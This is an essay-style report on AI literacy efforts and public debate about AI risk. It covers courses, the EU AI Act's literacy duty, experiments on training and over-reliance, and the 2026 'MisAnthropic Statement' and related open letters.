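The online course Elements of AI first aimed to teach 1 percent of Finns. In 2019 Finland's government offered it to the whole EU, hoping to reach 1 percent of Europeans, or about 4.5 million people, by the end of 2021. The course passed a million sign-ups worldwide in 2023. That total is well short of the European goal and includes people who didn't finish, but few efforts to explain AI have reached so many people. Someone who completes the course will understand roughly how a program ranks job applicants. But it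 was designed before chatbots became common, so it is less useful for understanding the dangers that the government institutes now work on.

Company programmes have bigger targets. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. The same year, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million for an academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, to train 400,000 teachers over five years. That is about $58 a teacher, enough for a short course but not for much follow-up. The companies know their products and can show teachers how to use them well. They also gain customers, and a teacher who learns on one company's chatbot may well bring it into the classroom. Their courses are therefore unlikely to spend much time on when not to use AI.

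The US government relies mostly on companies to inform the public about AI. More than 60 companies and other organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the White House's "Pledge to America's Youth" when it began in June 2025. They promised four years of resources for pupils and teachers, and each signer decides what to give. The White House portal *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents school training and a national student competition as part of a race that the country intends to win. This encourages AI use and may produce skilled users, but a school that wanted to teach its pupils about the risks would need other material.

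The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, offers a course on those risks. Its free textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers misuse, accidents, loss of control and ways to govern AI, and participants discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. The course suits students who might go into the field, but it reaches far fewer people than Elements of AI. The Center also campaigns, so the course is likely to include views on what governments should do.

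### The EU's duty on AI literacy

The EU AI Act makes AI literacy partly an employer's responsibility. The original Article 4 required firms that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Under the 2026 amendment, firms need only take measures that support its development.

The European Parliament and Council said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones. Both reasons are fair, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus does not need the training that a bank does. But the old wording gave inspectors something to check. Under the new wording, an employer that bought the recruitment software could send its personnel managers a short video and argue that it had taken a measure to support their literacy.

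In exchange, public bodies have to do more. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The Commission and the member states must also support firms' efforts, for instance with training and information. A board of national representatives must set common objectives.

The duty covers people who work with AI, not those it affects. Firms must consider the people they use a system on when deciding what to teach their staff, but they don't have to teach those people anything. From December 2027, another part of the Act will require employers to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to help decide about them. A one-line notice may help an applicant more than a course would, because it arrives when she can still ask how the employer reached its decision.

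### Does teaching make people safer users?

Randomised experiments, unlike enrolment numbers, can show whether a course works. The few experiments relevant to AI use give reason not to assume that all training helps.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues from several business schools and the Boston Consulting Group ran an experiment with 758 of the firm's consultants. About half of them worked on a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants working without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70 percent of those given GPT-4 and about 60 percent of those who also received brief training in using it.

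With about 125 people in each group, chance could explain the gap between 70 and 60. But there is no sign that the training protected anyone. The consultants had learned how to get more out of the model, which is a different skill from noticing when it is wrong.

Lessons about AI mistakes can also fail. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested one on a small group of Estonian high school students in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). The students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, some of them wrong, and followed the wrong ones 52 percent of the time. Those who had first read about the chatbot's weaknesses did not follow the wrong suggestions any less, but they rejected more of the correct ones.

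Research on false news offers some hope that informing the public works, and one of the few measures of how long the effect lasts. In 2020 Andrew Guess of Princeton and his colleagues tested a list of tips for spotting false news that Facebook had shown its users. Among Americans, reading the tips cut the share who rated a false headline as accurate from 32 to 24 percent, and some of the effect remained several weeks later. In a mostly rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect. Facebook's advice helped some readers, but it took outside researchers to find out which ones.

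The AI experiments measured people right away. A more useful experiment would choose at random which personnel managers get training, wait six months, and then give all of them a shortlist from which the software had wrongly excluded several women. Governments and companies are promising to train millions of people, so they could easily afford to try this before choosing a course.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

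Critics such as Timnit Gebru argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring. If they are right, scientists who warn about superintelligence make it harder for job applicants harmed by biased AI to get public attention.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its present effects on society, or its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more whichever headlines they had read.

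These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism. But participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of years of coverage. They also measured private worry, which has no fixed limit, while a committee has limited room on its agenda. The EU's Code of Practice and the International AI Safety Report both initially covered discrimination and later concentrated on catastrophic risks, for reasons that may have been good. If distraction happens, it is more likely among the experts and officials who choose what to work on than among newspaper readers.

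### Company warnings

AI companies warn about their own products, which is unusual. Some people take the warnings as candour. Others think they are marketing, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Still others suspect that the companies want to frighten the public into accepting rules that suit the companies.

Anthropic gets the most criticism of this kind because it emphasizes safety the most. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They wrote that the company warns of AI that improves itself and could escape control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules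 in its own interest.

The Center for AI Safety led the effort. In *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that people who want AI built as fast as possible signed alongside safety researchers. The effort did not put investors off the share sale, which went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, a record.

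Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered much the same charge in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, had objected to draft legislation that Anthropic circulated privately to US lawmakers, and asked why anyone should trust the company. Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer at the frontier raises the standard for everyone, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026).

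The argument depends on rivals following a company's example. They did copy Anthropic's idea of a safety framework, but several also weakened their commitments to pause, as Anthropic did in February. A company that influences its rivals can lower their safety standards as well as raise them.

Some of the signers' charges are stronger than others. Anthropic openly says that it is building the technology it warns about. It did weaken its pledge to pause, but it published its reasons, so the signers are unfair to say it did so "quietly". Its record on lobbying is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that softened a California safety bill, SB 1047, then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. A year later the company endorsed SB 53, which doesn't look like an attempt to shut out competitors, because the bill binds Anthropic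 and spares small developers.

One test of a company's candour is how much its warnings could harm its own business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This is some evidence of sincerity, but not much, because companies that sell shares have to list everything that might go wrong. Support for a law that would delay Anthropic's own releases would be stronger evidence, and its June proposal to let the government block a release comes close to that. Amodei could believe his warnings and still benefit from them. Sincerity is hard to establish from outside and perhaps matters less than whether the warnings are true.

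There is also no agreed definition of a safe AI company. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July index with only a C+, so the ranking is consistent with the decision of the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, to sign the November statement. Readers can't learn what level of safety would be good enough from the company's branding or from its critics. A performance standard for developers would define that level.

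### Academics and open letters

Professors who sign such letters deserve the same questions. Many signers of the November statement have no obvious stake in Anthropic, but some have ties to other AI companies. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023 for a token salary of one dollar. The published list gives the signers' jobs but not their shares, grants or consulting work. These interests do not make the charges false, but readers would want to know about similar ones if Anthropic had organised a letter against xAI.

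Expertise is another problem. Peter Scholze and James Maynard are among the best mathematicians alive, but that doesn't qualify them to judge a company's safety practices. Their names make the statement more newsworthy without adding evidence. What signers risk is also informative. A young researcher who might have applied to Anthropic gives up more by signing than a retired philosophy professor, who risks almost nothing.

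It is also hard to tell from a signature why the person signed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, interviewed some of the first signers. Many did not expect a pause, and relatively few feared an imminent threat to humanity. They signed to start a debate. The letter did start one, but nobody paused, and Elon Musk, one of the signers, set up xAI that year.

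Two months later the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did many of the professors who study their products. The companies' leaders and their critics were then telling the public the same thing, and the November statement shows how much they have since come to disagree.

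Surveys show what scientists believe better than open letters do, because they also reach people who would never sign a letter. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median among those who answered the question was 5 percent, but answers varied widely. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part in the survey, so worried researchers may be over-represented. Even so, the public learns more from the median and the range of answers than from a list of famous names.
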